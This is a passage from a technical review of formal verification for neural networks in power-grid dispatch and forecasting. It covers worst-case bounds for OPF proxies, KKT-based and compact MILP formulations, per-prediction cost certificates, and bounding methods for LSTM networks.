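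A tighter bound is useful even if the network's outputs are no safer, because an operator can rely only on what someone has proved. But 0.35 pu is a large violation. If the upper voltage limit were 1.1 pu, the guarantee would allow 1.45 pu. Giraud and colleagues accept that this bound may have to be lower before widespread use.

Because the penalty uses an average, it also leaves some components with large bounds. On the 118-bus grid, more than 70% of the generator bounds for the voltage network fell below 0.5% of the generator's capacity, but one generator still had a bound of 10.8%. A penalty on the largest bound would target that generator directly.

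### Smaller domains

Giraud and colleagues also verified the networks trained with the penalty over narrower load ranges, without retraining them. They narrowed the original range of 60% to 100% by the same amount at each end, up to 20 percentage points. At 20 points, only 80% remains, so the domain is a single set of loads.

For the power networks, almost all the bounds fell close to zero. The most that remained was 5% of the original bound, for generator power on the 300-bus grid. For the voltage networks, large bounds remained even in very small domains. Giraud and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear formulas for power and current, which keep the verifier from closing the gap.

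If they are right, the bounds for the voltage networks over the full domain are probably loose too. But some of the remaining violations could be real. On the 300-bus grid, the test samples include a generator violation of 3.70 pu, or about 370 MW, even with the penalty. Running the network once at the 80% point would give the exact violation there. If that violation is close to zero while the bound for a tiny domain around the point is large, most of the bound comes from the relaxation.

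### Load served at each bus

The voltage network has another weakness that the violation bounds don't capture. Its predicted voltages determine how much power flows into each bus, and an error in that flow can be offset only by changing the setting of a generator at the bus. If the bus has only a load, the error means that the predicted voltages correspond to a load that differs from the real one.

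On the 793-bus grid, the penalty lowered the share of load served per bus from 89.5% to 84.9% for active power and from 81.7% to 72.0% for reactive power. The average error at a bus is the remainder, so it rose to 15.1% and 28.0%. On the two smallest grids the share fell by at most 0.3 percentage points, and on the 300-bus grid it rose slightly.

The totals for the whole grid look much better because surpluses at some buses cancel shortfalls at others. With the penalty, the 793-bus network served 98.7% of the total active load and 97.5% of the total reactive load. These are imbalances of 1.3% and 2.5%, although Giraud and colleagues write that the overall balance stays within the 1% they consider acceptable.

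The 0.35 pu bound therefore applies only to the predicted voltages. If an operator applied the generator settings, the real loads would still draw their actual power, and the voltages on the grid would differ from the predictions. Giraud and colleagues verified generator power, line currents and voltages, but give no worst-case bound for the load error at buses without a generator. Training could therefore lower the voltage bound partly by predicting voltages that fit somewhat different loads, and the results on the 793-bus grid are consistent with that. Giraud and colleagues plan to look for proved bounds on the power-flow solution itself, which would apply to the voltages that the real loads produce.

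## Distance to the optimal or correct answer

A power dispatch can stay within every limit and still cost far more than the optimal one. To prove how far a network's output can be from the correct answer, a verifier needs a description of that answer for every input in the domain, including inputs for which no one has computed it. For a power grid, the description can be an optimization problem, such as DC-OPF, or a physical equation, such as the formula for power in terms of voltages.

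### Decisions, costs and equations

The distance between decisions is how far the predicted dispatch ŷ is from the optimal dispatch y*. Venzke and colleagues divide each generator's error by the width of its operating range and take the largest result:

distance = max over generators i of |ŷ_i − y*_i| / (y_i^max − y_i^min).

Suboptimality is the difference in cost between the network's output ŷ and the optimal solution y*, c·ŷ − c·y*, where c lists each generator's cost per megawatt-hour. Physical error is the difference between a network's output and the value that a known equation gives for the same input. This measure doesn't require an optimum, so it suits networks that approximate the physics of the grid.

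Suppose a grid has two generators and no line limits. Generator 1 costs 10 per MWh and can produce up to 80 MW. Generator 2 costs 30 per MWh and can produce up to 50 MW. Demand d lies between 60 and 100 MW. The cheapest dispatch uses generator 1 for everything up to 80 MW and generator 2 only for the rest. A network instead sets generator 1 to 20 + 0.6d, and generator 2, as the slack generator, supplies the remaining 0.4d − 20. Both generators stay within their limits at every demand, but the costs differ:

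| Demand (MW) | Generator 1: predicted | Generator 1: optimal | Predicted cost per hour | Optimal cost per hour | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 56 | 60 | 680 | 600 | 80 (13%) |
| 70 | 62 | 70 | 860 | 700 | 160 (23%) |
| 80 | 68 | 80 | 1,040 | 800 | 240 (30%) |
| 90 | 74 | 80 | 1,220 | 1,100 | 120 (11%) |
| 100 | 80 | 80 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 0 |

The extra cost is 8d − 400 up to 80 MW and 1,200 − 12d above that, so it reaches its maximum of 240 per hour at d = 80. The network's output is a single straight line over the whole domain, so the peak comes from the optimal solution, in which each further megawatt costs 30 instead of 10 once generator 1 reaches its limit.

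Testing only the two ends of the domain would give extra costs of 80 and 0. Where a network is linear, its violation of a fixed limit is always largest at the edge of the linear region, but its extra cost can peak in the middle. Venzke and colleagues found the worst inputs for violations, cost and distance on the boundary of the domain, but the example shows that this isn't always the case.

The distance is also largest at d = 80, where each generator is 12 MW from its optimal output. That is 15% of generator 1's range and 24% of generator 2's, so the distance is 24%. If generator 2 cost 10.10 per MWh instead of 30, the distance would still be 24%, but the extra cost would be only 1.20 per hour. Customers would hardly notice the error, but the owner of generator 1 would still lose 12 MW of sales.

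### Predictions that cost less than the optimum

Suppose another network always sets generator 1's output to the demand d. At a demand of 90 MW, it uses 90 MW of cheap power and costs 900 per hour, while the optimal cost is 1,100, so the suboptimality is −200. The prediction looks cheaper because it includes 10 MW that generator 1 can't produce. The optimum has to satisfy the generator limits, so a prediction that breaks one can cost less.

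This network's extra cost is zero up to 80 MW and negative above that, so its worst-case suboptimality over the domain is zero. A perfect network would have the same worst case, even though this network exceeds generator 1's limit by 20 MW at d = 100. A bound on suboptimality is useful only alongside a bound on violations, or when a repair step makes every output of the proxy feasible.

Test results from Venzke and colleagues show the effect. On the 300-bus grid, their networks had an average suboptimality of −0.02%, while the largest line violation in each sample averaged 96 MW.

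### The two-level problem

To find the worst extra cost, one has to solve

maximise c·ŷ − c·y

where d is in the domain, ŷ is the network's prediction for d, and y is the cheapest dispatch that serves d within the limits.

The last condition contains its own optimization problem, so the full problem is bilevel. The outer level searches for the worst demand, and the inner level finds the optimal dispatch for each demand. A MILP solver can't use "y is the cheapest dispatch" as a constraint.

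Venzke and colleagues replace the inner problem with its KKT conditions. In a linear program, every point that satisfies these conditions is optimal. For the two generators, leaving out the two limits that the optimal dispatch never reaches, they are

y1 + y2 = d, y1 ≤ 80, y2 ≥ 0

10 + μ1 = λ

30 − μ2 = λ

μ1·(80 − y1) = 0

μ2·y2 = 0, with μ1 ≥ 0 and μ2 ≥ 0.

Here λ is the cost of serving one more megawatt. The multipliers μ1 and μ2 measure how much the two limits affect the cost, and each can be positive only when the dispatch is at its limit. At a demand of 70 MW, generator 2 is off, so μ2 = 20, μ1 = 0 and λ = 10. At 90 MW, generator 1 is at its maximum, so μ1 = 20, μ2 = 0 and λ = 30.

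The last two equations multiply variables together, which a MILP doesn't allow. A binary variable r and a large constant M can replace each product:

80 − y1 ≤ M·r and μ1 ≤ M·(1 − r).

If r = 0, generator 1 must be at 80 MW, and if r = 1, μ1 must be zero. The problem is then a MILP with a binary variable for each undecided ReLU and another for each limit. On the 118-bus grid, the upper and lower limits of 19 generators and 186 lines add 410 binary variables. To bound the distance, the solver maximises a different objective under the same constraints.

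If M is too small, it excludes real solutions. In the example, μ1 and μ2 always add up to 20. If M limited each of them to 15, the only demand left in the program would be 80 MW, where both can be 10. The worst extra cost in the example happens to be at 80 MW, but for a network with its worst extra cost at 95 MW, the bound would be too low. Venzke and colleagues set M to 100,000 and checked each solution to make sure the constants weren't restricting it. This M is probably large enough for ordinary generation costs, but the check doesn't prove it. With the limit of 15, the solution with both multipliers at 10 would pass the check even though M had excluded every other demand.

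### Worst cases on grids with up to 118 buses

Venzke and colleagues applied this method to the networks whose constraint violations they had already bounded. The table compares the results with the largest values in the samples, again as averages over five networks per grid:

| Buses | Distance: samples | Distance: worst case | Suboptimality: samples | Suboptimality: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
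| 9 | 1.2% | 1.4% | 3.3% | 3.8% |
| 30 | 2.0% | 6.4% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| 39 | 6.2% | 64.4% | 0.6% | 3.1% |
| 57 | 0.5% | 18.6% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 118 | 35.0% | 265.7% | 0.2% | 1.6% |

On the 118-bus grid, the worst distance was 265.7% of a generator's range, compared with 35.0% in the samples. The optimal output is always within the range, so the prediction must violate the generator's limits by at least 165.7% of the range, which accounts for most of the distance. In 12 of the 25 networks, the worst distance was at the slack generator.

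The worst suboptimality on the same grid was only 1.6%, compared with 0.2% in the samples. Venzke and colleagues divide the extra cost by the cost of running the grid at 100% load, even when the actual load is lower, so the networks could exceed the optimal cost by more than 1.6% at lower loads. In the two-generator example, this method would turn the 30% at d = 80 into 17%, because the optimal cost at 100 MW is 1,400. The figure also excludes the cost of correcting predictions that break limits.

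The solver took an average of 0.3 minutes to find both worst cases on the four smaller grids and 25.6 minutes on the 118-bus grid. It could not close the gap on the 162-bus and 300-bus grids within three hours. The networks are the same as before, so the doubt about ReLUs fixed from the data applies to these guarantees too.

Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis solved the same kind of problem for 162 buses with much smaller networks. They compared standard networks with ones trained to satisfy the KKT conditions:

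| Buses | Worst distance: standard | Worst distance: KKT | Worst suboptimality: standard | Worst suboptimality: KKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 78% | 69% | 10% | 9% |
| 118 | 542% | 306% | 13% | 7% |
| 162 | 788% | 482% | 58% | 69% |

The paper states that both measures improved on all three grids, but on the 162-bus grid the worst suboptimality rose from 58% to 69%. KKT training also reduced the worst generator violation on that grid, so some of the rise in cost could come from the network no longer relying on power that the generators can't produce. The results can't confirm this.

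A penalty on generator limits alone can have the same side effect. On the 118-bus grid, the exponential penalty gave the lowest worst-case generator violation of all the networks, 177 MW, but raised the worst distance from 542% to 658% and the worst suboptimality from 13% to 17%.

### Dropping the optimality conditions

The KKT conditions make the MILP much larger, and for cost they turn out to be unnecessary. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, let the solver choose any feasible dispatch y:

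maximise c·ŷ − c·y

where d is in the domain, ŷ is the network's prediction for d, and y is any dispatch that serves d within the limits.

The solver subtracts the cost of y and maximizes the difference. If y were not an optimal dispatch, replacing it with a cheaper one for the same demand would increase the difference. At the maximum, y must therefore be optimal, even though no constraint requires it.

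At a demand of 80 MW, the example network's output costs 1,040 per hour. If the solver sets generator 1 to 70 MW and generator 2 to 10 MW, y costs 1,000 and the difference is 40. If it sets generator 1 to 80 MW and turns generator 2 off, y costs 800 and the difference is 240, which is the true worst case.

This shortcut doesn't work for the distance between decisions. If the solver maximises |ŷ − y| over all feasible dispatches, it selects the one farthest from the prediction, regardless of cost. At a demand of 60 MW, the network sets generator 1 to 56 MW, and the optimal output is 60 MW. But a dispatch of 10 MW from generator 1 and 50 MW from generator 2 is also feasible, so the solver would return a distance of 46 MW. This is a valid upper bound, but the true worst distance over the whole domain is 12 MW. The 46 MW mostly reflects how much the generators' outputs can vary. An exact bound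 still requires the optimality conditions.

Chen and colleagues assume that the proxy's predictions are always feasible. The argument above holds without this assumption, but feasibility ensures that the gap is never negative and that it represents a real extra cost. Their proxy first moves any generator output beyond a limit back to that limit. It then shifts all the outputs by the same amount until they add up to the demand, holding any generator at a limit once it reaches it. If the network predicted 85 and 10 MW for a demand of 80 MW, the first step would give 80 and 10 MW, and the second would give 75 and 5 MW. Both steps are piecewise linear, so a MILP can represent them exactly.

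The proxy can, however, exceed the line limits, and the DC-OPF problem adds a penalty to the cost for each megawatt of overload. The worst-case gap therefore includes both generation costs and overload penalties.

The method also covers problems that have no usable KKT conditions, such as the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Each item is either in or out, so the optimality conditions for continuous problems don't apply. Chen and colleagues verified a proxy that scores each item and packs the items in order of score. With 50 items, the solver found the exact worst case when the item values and the weight limit could vary by up to 10%. With 80 items and 20% variation, the gap between the solver's bounds was still 1,350% after six hours.

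### What the smaller problem achieves

For the DC-OPF tests, Chen and colleagues used an input domain in which loads rise and fall together. Each load is its reference value multiplied by the sum of a common factor, which stays within 20% of 1, and an individual deviation of up to five percentage points. Any two loads can therefore differ by at most ten percentage points relative to their reference values, which excludes many of the unrealistic combinations that a box domain would allow.

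The compact formulation reduced the number of binary variables from 861 to 325 on the 300-bus grid and from 7,281 to 1,353 on the 1,354-bus grid. With a 2% variation in the common factor, the solver needed 421 seconds on the 300-bus grid instead of 1,303. At 5%, it needed 2.9 hours instead of 4.9. The KKT formulation was faster in only two cases, both of which took less than two seconds.

Neither formulation gave an exact answer within six hours for the 300-bus grid with a variation of 10% or more, or for the 1,354-bus grid with any variation. The table gives the worst-case gap in thousands of dollars for some of the domains. The gradient attack follows the slope of the extra cost:

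| Buses | Common variation | Gradient attack | Best input found by the solver | Proved upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 20% | 6.0 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| 300 | 5% | 572 | 651 | 651 |
| 300 | 20% | 572 | 583 | 9,290 |
| 1,354 | 0% | 381 | 381 | 26,000 |
| 1,354 | 20% | 571 | 579 | 235,790 |

On the largest grid, the proved bound was about 400 times the worst gap anyone had found. At that size, the compact formulation finds bad inputs but gives almost no useful guarantee. The solver found even its best inputs there by starting from the gradient attack's result. When it started from the reference loads, it found a gap of only about $360,000 in six hours, while the attack had found one of $571,000 in 76 seconds.

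The solver also missed a known input on the 300-bus grid. The domain with 20% variation contains the one with 5%, so its worst gap must be at least the 651 thousand dollars found in the 5% domain. The largest gap the solver found in the 20% domain was 583 thousand dollars.

A gradient attack on cost needs the slopes of both the network's cost and the optimal cost. Computing the optimal cost's slope exactly would require solving an optimization problem at every step, so Chen and colleagues instead use the solutions of 50,000 sampled problems. The optimal cost in DC-OPF is a convex function of the loads, so the tangent at any solved sample never rises above it. For any given set of loads, the highest tangent therefore gives an estimate of the optimal cost that is never too high.

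In the two-generator example, the tangent at 70 MW is 10d and the tangent at 90 MW is 30d − 1,600. The higher of the two equals the true optimal cost at every demand. With only the 70 MW sample, the estimated optimal cost at 100 MW would be 1,000 instead of 1,400, which would overstate the network's gap by 400. Finding the true gap therefore requires solving the optimization problem once at the final input.

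The attack on cost was much less reliable than the gradient search that Nellikkath and colleagues used for power imbalances. On the 118-bus grid with 20% variation, a developer who relied on the attack alone would have underestimated the worst gap by more than a factor of ten.

### Error against the power-flow equations

AC-OPF is non-convex, so the compact formulation covers it in principle, but the solver would have to handle products of voltages as well as ReLUs. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis, 2022) reports that an earlier attempt to find the exact worst line violation of an AC-OPF network on a 39-bus grid did not succeed within five hours. The paper leaves out the optimization and looks for the largest error a network can make on the AC power-flow equations.

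Their networks take the real and imaginary parts of the voltage at every bus. They predict the squared voltage magnitudes, the power that enters the grid at each bus and the squared current in each line. An exact formula gives each of these quantities as a sum of products of two voltage components, xᵀMx, where the matrix M is known. The worst underestimate is therefore

e = max over x of (xᵀMx − f̂(x)),

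where f̂(x) is the network's prediction. The worst overestimate is the maximum of the opposite difference. No inner optimization is necessary because the formula gives the correct answer directly.

A proven bound on a network's error lets an engineer add a safety margin. If the network predicts that 95 MW enters the grid at a bus and is proven to underestimate by at most 3 MW, the true value is at most 98 MW.

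Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis let each load vary by 50% in either direction. They also restrict the search to voltages for which the network's predictions are within the grid's limits. An optimizer that used the network in place of the equations would choose only such voltages. But the guarantee doesn't cover acceptable voltages for which the network wrongly predicts a violation.

The exact problem is very hard to solve because it contains binary variables for the ReLUs and a quadratic function that may be non-convex. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis relax both. They replace each product of two variables with a new variable and require only that the new variables form a positive semidefinite matrix. This condition is convex and every real set of products satisfies it, but so do many impossible values. For a single voltage v, the condition requires the new variable V, which stands for v²,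 to be at least v² and sets no upper limit on it.

Multiplying known constraints together tightens the relaxation. If v lies between 0.9 and 1.1 pu, then (1.1 − v)(v − 0.9) can't be negative. Expanding this product and replacing v² with V gives

V ≤ 2v − 0.99.

At v = 1, V must now lie between 1 and 1.01. Constraints of this type are called Sherali–Adams cuts.

A problem with many constraints has too many such products to include them all. The 14-bus grid, for example, has 398 linear constraints and therefore 158,404 products. Sequential Targeted Tightening solves the relaxation with a few cuts, finds the products that the solution violates most, adds those as cuts and solves it again. Every round gives a valid upper bound that is no higher than the one before. In one run on the 14-bus grid, adding 32 cuts over four rounds also eliminated violations in about 2,500 other products.

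The networks had a single hidden layer and learned corrections to a linear approximation of the equations. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis ran ten rounds for each error and then gave Gurobi the same amount of time on the exact problem. The table shows how many times larger Gurobi's upper bound was for the error in active power, at five highly connected buses on each grid:

| Buses | ReLUs | Average ratio | Lowest ratio | Average time |
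|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 25 | 37.8 | 8.6 | 16 s |
| 57 | 50 | 46.3 | 3.2 | 128 s |
| 118 | 75 | 7.7 | 1.5 | 319 s |
| 200 | 100 | 3,041 | 30.7 | 2,007 s |

For reactive power, Gurobi's bound was also always larger, though only by a factor of 1.1 in one case on the 118-bus grid. These ratios compare two upper bounds, so they don't measure how close either is to the true worst error, and a bound 3,000 times tighter than a very loose one may still be too loose to use.

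Gurobi outperformed the relaxation in a case where the quadratic part of the problem was convex. It found the exact worst overestimate of a squared voltage on the 57-bus grid almost 100 times faster than the relaxation came within 5% of that value.

The times also leave out the calculation of input ranges for the ReLUs, which took almost five hours even with a limit of 75 seconds per range. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis say numerical instability was their greatest difficulty, and they had to loosen the tolerances to keep the solver from stalling. Their largest matrix had 599 rows and columns, and they expect much larger ones to be impractical.

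### A certificate for each prediction

All these methods look for the worst input in advance. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) argues that using verification to decide whether to adopt a proxy takes a lot of computation and leads to "overly pessimistic conclusions". A proxy can have an average gap below 1% and a worst-case gap above 100%, so rejecting it because of a few bad inputs gives up its speed on all the others.

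One proposal is to check each prediction as it is made. One network predicts the dispatch, and another predicts prices, which are used to calculate a lower bound on the optimal cost. If the cost of the predicted dispatch is close enough to this bound, the program accepts the dispatch. Otherwise, a conventional solver finds the optimal one.

In the two-generator example, take any price λ. The cost of a dispatch is

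10·y1 + 30·y2 = λd − (λ − 10)·y1 − (λ − 30)·y2.

For a price λ between 10 and 30, the right-hand side is smallest when generator 1 produces 80 MW and generator 2 produces nothing. Any dispatch that serves the demand therefore costs at least λd − 80(λ − 10).

Suppose demand is 98 MW. The network's dispatch costs 1,364 per hour and the optimum costs 1,340, so the true gap is 1.8%. If the price network predicts 29.9, the lower bound on the optimal cost is 1,338.2. The dispatch costs at most 1.93% more than the optimum, so a program with a 2% tolerance accepts it without computing the optimum. If the price network predicts 29, the lower bound is 1,322 and the calculated gap is 3.2%. The program then calls the solver, although the dispatch was within the tolerance. An inaccurate price can cause unnecessary solver calls like this one, but it can't make the program accept a dispatch that costs over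 2% more than the optimum.

Klamkin and colleagues tested the method on grids with up to 9,241 buses. Each test consisted of 240,000 load samples, as many as an hourly simulation of one day with 10,000 scenarios would need. The table shows how many times faster the combined program was than the solver alone, for networks trained with a 1% tolerance in mind:

| Buses | Solver alone | Both networks alone | 0.5% tolerance | 1% tolerance | 2% tolerance |
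|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,354 | 90.8 s | 0.03 s | 1.9 | 1,783 | 2,164 |
| 2,869 | 199.7 s | 0.09 s | 50 | 388 | 1,799 |
| 9,241 | 711.2 s | 0.64 s | 64 | 925 | 1,113 |

The training loss ignored any sample with a gap below 1%, which explains the poor results at 0.5%. Networks trained to reduce the average gap were 82 to 168 times faster than the solver at 0.5% and 333 to 707 times faster at 1%.

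On the largest grid, a 925-fold speed-up leaves the solver about 0.13 seconds, enough to solve roughly 40 typical problems out of 240,000. This supports the claim that bad predictions are rare, at least for loads sampled the same way as the training data.

The speed-ups exclude training, which took 70 minutes on the largest grid. The solver could finish almost six batches of 240,000 problems in that time, so the networks save time overall only if an operator runs the simulation repeatedly. The comparison also ran the networks on a powerful GPU and the solver on 24 processors, although Klamkin and colleagues favored the solver in two ways, by assuming that it could divide its work perfectly and by leaving out the time it needs to set up each problem.

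The check guarantees that every accepted dispatch is within the chosen tolerance of the optimal cost. It doesn't depend on an input domain, so it still holds if the loads move outside the training range, as long as the dispatch and the prices are feasible. It also works with any activation function. Klamkin and colleagues use softplus, a smooth curve that the exact MILP encoding of a ReLU can't represent. But they treat line limits as soft, as Chen and colleagues do, so a dispatch that overloads a line can pass if the penalty is within the tolerance.

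The check doesn't limit how often the program will need the solver or how long an answer will take. With a 2% tolerance and perfect prices, the network in the two-generator example would pass only for demands above about 97.8 MW, so the solver would have to handle the other 94% of the range. The cost would stay within 2% of the optimum, but the program would save almost no time.

Verification gives a worst-case bound that covers every input in the domain before the network is used, and it requires no solver afterwards. For the same network, the bound is 30%, which most operators would reject. The check on each prediction is more useful than that bound if a solver is available and an occasional delay is harmless, as in a large simulation. If an operator has to act before a solver could finish, a failed check leaves no certified dispatch, and only the bound proved in advance still applies.

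## Bounding the outputs of LSTM networks

A demand forecast has no optimal cost to check it against, so guarantees for an LSTM forecaster have to come from bounds computed in advance. These bounds are harder to compute than those for a ReLU network, because an LSTM multiplies curved functions (sigmoid and tanh) together and feeds the results back into itself at the next time step.

### The gates

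An LSTM layer carries two vectors from one time step to the next, a memory c (the cell state) and an output h (the hidden state). At step t it receives a new input x_t, such as the latest hour's demand, and calculates

f_t = σ(W_f·[x_t, h_{t−1}] + b_f)

i_t = σ(W_i·[x_t, h_{t−1}] + b_i)

o_t = σ(W_o·[x_t, h_{t−1}] + b_o)

g_t = tanh(W_g·[x_t, h_{t−1}] + b_g)

c_t = f_t·c_{t−1} + i_t·g_t

h_t = o_t·tanh(c_t).

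Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which rises from 0 to 1. The tanh function rises from −1 to 1. Square brackets join two vectors into one, and the products in the last two lines are taken entry by entry.

The forget gate f_t is the share of the old memory that the layer keeps. The candidate g_t is new content for the memory, and the input gate i_t is the share of it that the layer adds. The layer's output h is the tanh of the new memory multiplied by the output gate o_t. If a unit's memory is 2, its forget gate 0.9, its input gate 0.5 and its candidate 0.6, the new memory is 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.1. With an output gate of 0.5, the output is 0.5 × tanh(2.1) = 0.49. After the last step, a linear layer turns h into the forecast.

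### Why the ReLU encoding does not carry over

Sigmoid and tanh are curved everywhere, so the exact MILP encoding of a ReLU doesn't work for them. Piecewise linear functions can enclose them from above and below, but that takes more binary variables and gives a bound instead of the exact value.

The products would remain a problem even if the activation functions were linear. Both factors in f_t·c_{t−1} depend on the inputs, and a MILP constraint can't contain the product of two variables. Each unit has five nonlinear activations and three products per time step, so an LSTM with 32 units that reads 24 hours of demand contains 3,840 activations and 2,304 products.

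Looseness also accumulates over time. Suppose each step multiplies the existing excess width of the memory's range by 0.9, and the relaxations add another 0.02. After 24 steps the range is 0.18 too wide, and the excess can never be more than 0.2. If the factor is 1.1, the excess after 24 steps is 1.77 and keeps growing. The factor can exceed 1 even though the forget gate is always below 1, because h_{t−1} also enters all four gates.

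The most direct approach is to unroll the network over a fixed window, with one copy of the layer per time step and the same weights in each. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) applies this idea to networks that control agents in a simulated environment. The method first propagates bounds through the time steps to fix some of the binary variables, then writes the recurrent equations for each step directly into a MILP instead of building one large feed-forward network. The paper reports times up to ten times shorter than those of earlier methods. But the constraints have to be piecewise linear, so the method can handle an LSTM only with piecewise linear approximations of its nonlinear functions. The experiments use plain recurrent networks, which have no gates.

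### One cell with intervals and with planes

*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) includes a small example that shows how much the bounding method matters. It is the first step of an LSTM with two units and one input x between −1.2 and 1.2. The memory starts at zero, so the forget gate has no effect. The value that enters every gate and the candidate is x in unit 1 and 0.5x + 1 in unit 2. The network classifies by picking the unit with the larger output, and the property to prove is that unit 2's output, h2, is always larger than unit 1's output, h1.

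Interval arithmetic gives these ranges:

| Quantity | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value entering the gates | −1.2 to 1.2 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Input and output gates | 0.23 to 0.77 | 0.60 to 0.83 |
| Candidate | −0.83 to 0.83 | 0.38 to 0.92 |
| Memory | −0.64 to 0.64 | 0.23 to 0.77 |
| Output | −0.43 to 0.43 | 0.13 to 0.54 |

The lower bound on h2 − h1 is 0.13 − 0.43 = −0.30, so the property remains unproved. The true minimum is 0.10, at x = 1.2. Some of the gap between the bound and this minimum arises inside unit 1, where a memory of −0.64 would require a gate value from x = 1.2 and a candidate from x = −1.2. More arises in the final subtraction, because h1 is largest at x = 1.2 and h2 is smallest at x = −1.2.

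A linear relaxation keeps track of x. The output h2 = σ(o2)·tanh(c2), where o2 is the value entering the output gate, forms a curved surface over the rectangle of possible values of o2 and c2. Any plane below this surface gives a valid lower bound, for example

h2 ≥ 0.04·o2 + 0.46·c2 + 0.01.

A similar plane bounds the memory c2 from below, and two others bound h1 and c1 from above. Substituting each bound into the next leaves a single linear function of x, and Ryou and colleagues find that it is never below −0.11. This bound is much tighter than −0.30 but still doesn't prove the property.

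The plane for h2 has the smallest average distance to the surface, but the property is closest to failing at x = 1.2, where this plane is 0.11 too low. A second valid plane,

h2 ≥ 0.13·o2 + 0.63·c2 − 0.17,

is only 0.02 too low at x = 1.2, though it is much worse at the other end. Any weighted average of two valid lower planes is also valid. With weights of 0.31 and 0.69, and similar adjustments for the other quantities, the lower bound on h2 − h1 rises to 0.01, which proves the property.

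The published example gives the range of c2 as −0.79 to 0.62, but c2 is 0.77 at x = 1.2. Both planes for h2 lie below the surface on the range in the table, so the error seems to be in the published range and not in the bounds.

### Finding the planes

The best line below a ReLU, a sigmoid or a tanh has a simple formula, but the best plane below a product of gates does not. POPQORN, a verifier from 2019, searches for each plane by gradient descent. According to Ryou and colleagues, this search is slow and is not guaranteed to find the best plane.

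The verifier PROVER picks 100 random points in the rectangle and uses a linear program to find the plane that is below the surface at all of them and as close to it as possible on average. The plane may still be above the surface between those points, so PROVER calculates the largest overshoot over the whole rectangle and lowers the plane by that amount.

It can find the largest overshoot without searching the whole rectangle, because that overshoot must be at a corner or at a point where the slope of the gap is zero, either along an edge or in the interior. The interior points for σ(x)·tanh(y) are solutions of a fourth-degree equation in one unknown, and σ(x)·y has no such points. Sampling therefore affects only how tight the plane is, whereas the samples that Venzke and colleagues used to fix ReLUs could make a bound invalid.

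To get several candidate planes, PROVER cuts the rectangle along each diagonal and repeats the procedure with samples from each of the four resulting triangles. Every plane must still be valid on the whole rectangle. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights of the five planes for every product in the network to tighten the final bound. As with the slopes in α-CROWN, the weights give a valid bound whenever the search stops.

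### What happens as the window grows

Ryou and colleagues compared PROVER with POPQORN on only ten images of handwritten digits, using an LSTM with 32 units that reads each image in seven slices. When just the first slice could change, POPQORN took an average of 2,160 seconds per image. PROVER took 65 seconds with a single plane for each bound and 348 seconds with the weighted planes, and both versions proved robustness to larger changes than POPQORN did.

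A second test let every slice change, by up to 0.01 per pixel, and used the first 100 correctly classified images:

| Slices | Layers | Units per layer | Proved, single planes | Proved, weighted planes | Seconds per image, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 32 | 89% | 91% | 14.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 65% | 95% | 43.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 128 | 95% | 95% | 52.4 |
| 7 | 1 | 32 | 56% | 63% | 32.1 |

Quadrupling the number of LSTM units slowed the proofs but did not reduce the share of images proved robust. Cutting each image into seven slices instead of four, which gives the network more time steps, lowered that share from 91% to 63%. Looser bounds may not explain the whole drop, since some of the unproved images may really be vulnerable, but the results suggest that the number of time steps matters more than the number of units.

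The largest LSTM in the study has four layers of 256 units and recognises six human activities from up to six seconds of motion data. It is probably as wide as many demand forecasters in use. But a forecaster that takes a week of hourly demand as input has 168 time steps, and the results give no evidence that the bounds would still be useful after that many.

The input changes that PROVER can handle are also small. For a network that recognises 35 spoken words, it proved 46% of recordings robust when every sample of the sound wave could change by up to 0.001% of the recording's peak. On a demand series that peaks at 100 MW, the same proportion is 1 kW, far below any realistic meter error. The comparison is rough because the speech system squares the signal and takes logarithms before the LSTM, and both steps loosen the bounds.

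### Splitting the gates

Branch and bound can tighten the planes further by splitting the range of a gate. In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) use a rule similar to GenBaB's and choose the split point that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines. They can also leave the range unsplit, so a split never makes the relaxation of that function looser.

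Each split doubles the number of cases, so the choice of unit matters. Lin and Hong rank the units at every time step by SHAP scores, which estimate how much each value contributes to the network's answer. A bad ranking wastes time but can't produce a false proof. The method keeps only the five highest-ranked units whose ranges include zero, which allows at most 31 splits. It splits the earliest units first because loose bounds at an early step carry through to all later steps.

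Their baseline is bound propagation from POPQORN. For each of 50 images of digits, they raise the permitted change per time step from 0.005 to 0.1 in steps of 0.001. When the baseline first fails, they try splitting. The table shows how many of the failures they recovered for LSTMs:

| Time steps | 4 units | 8 units | 16 units | 32 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 of 44 | 22 of 40 | 23 of 27 | 14 of 16 |
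| 2 | 19 of 50 | 38 of 49 | 32 of 43 | 23 of 34 |
| 4 | 24 of 50 | 23 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| 7 | 11 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

Splitting recovered 64% of failures with two time steps and 21% (42 of 200) with seven. The networks with one time step have no feedback, so that row provides little evidence about recurrence.

A recovery is also a modest gain, because it means the proof succeeded at the first radius where the baseline had failed, which may be only 0.001 larger than the radius already proved. PROVER had outperformed the same baseline in 2020, on an LSTM with 32 units and seven steps. Lin and Hong don't compare their method with PROVER, so the results don't show whether theirs is better.

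They also tested plain recurrent networks with up to 128 units on pen strokes of 30 to 45 time steps. Across all lengths and both activation functions, splitting recovered 142 of 400 failures with 16 units and 21 of 400 with 128 units. A fixed number of splits removes a smaller part of the looseness in the bounds as the network and the window grow.

### Reachable sets

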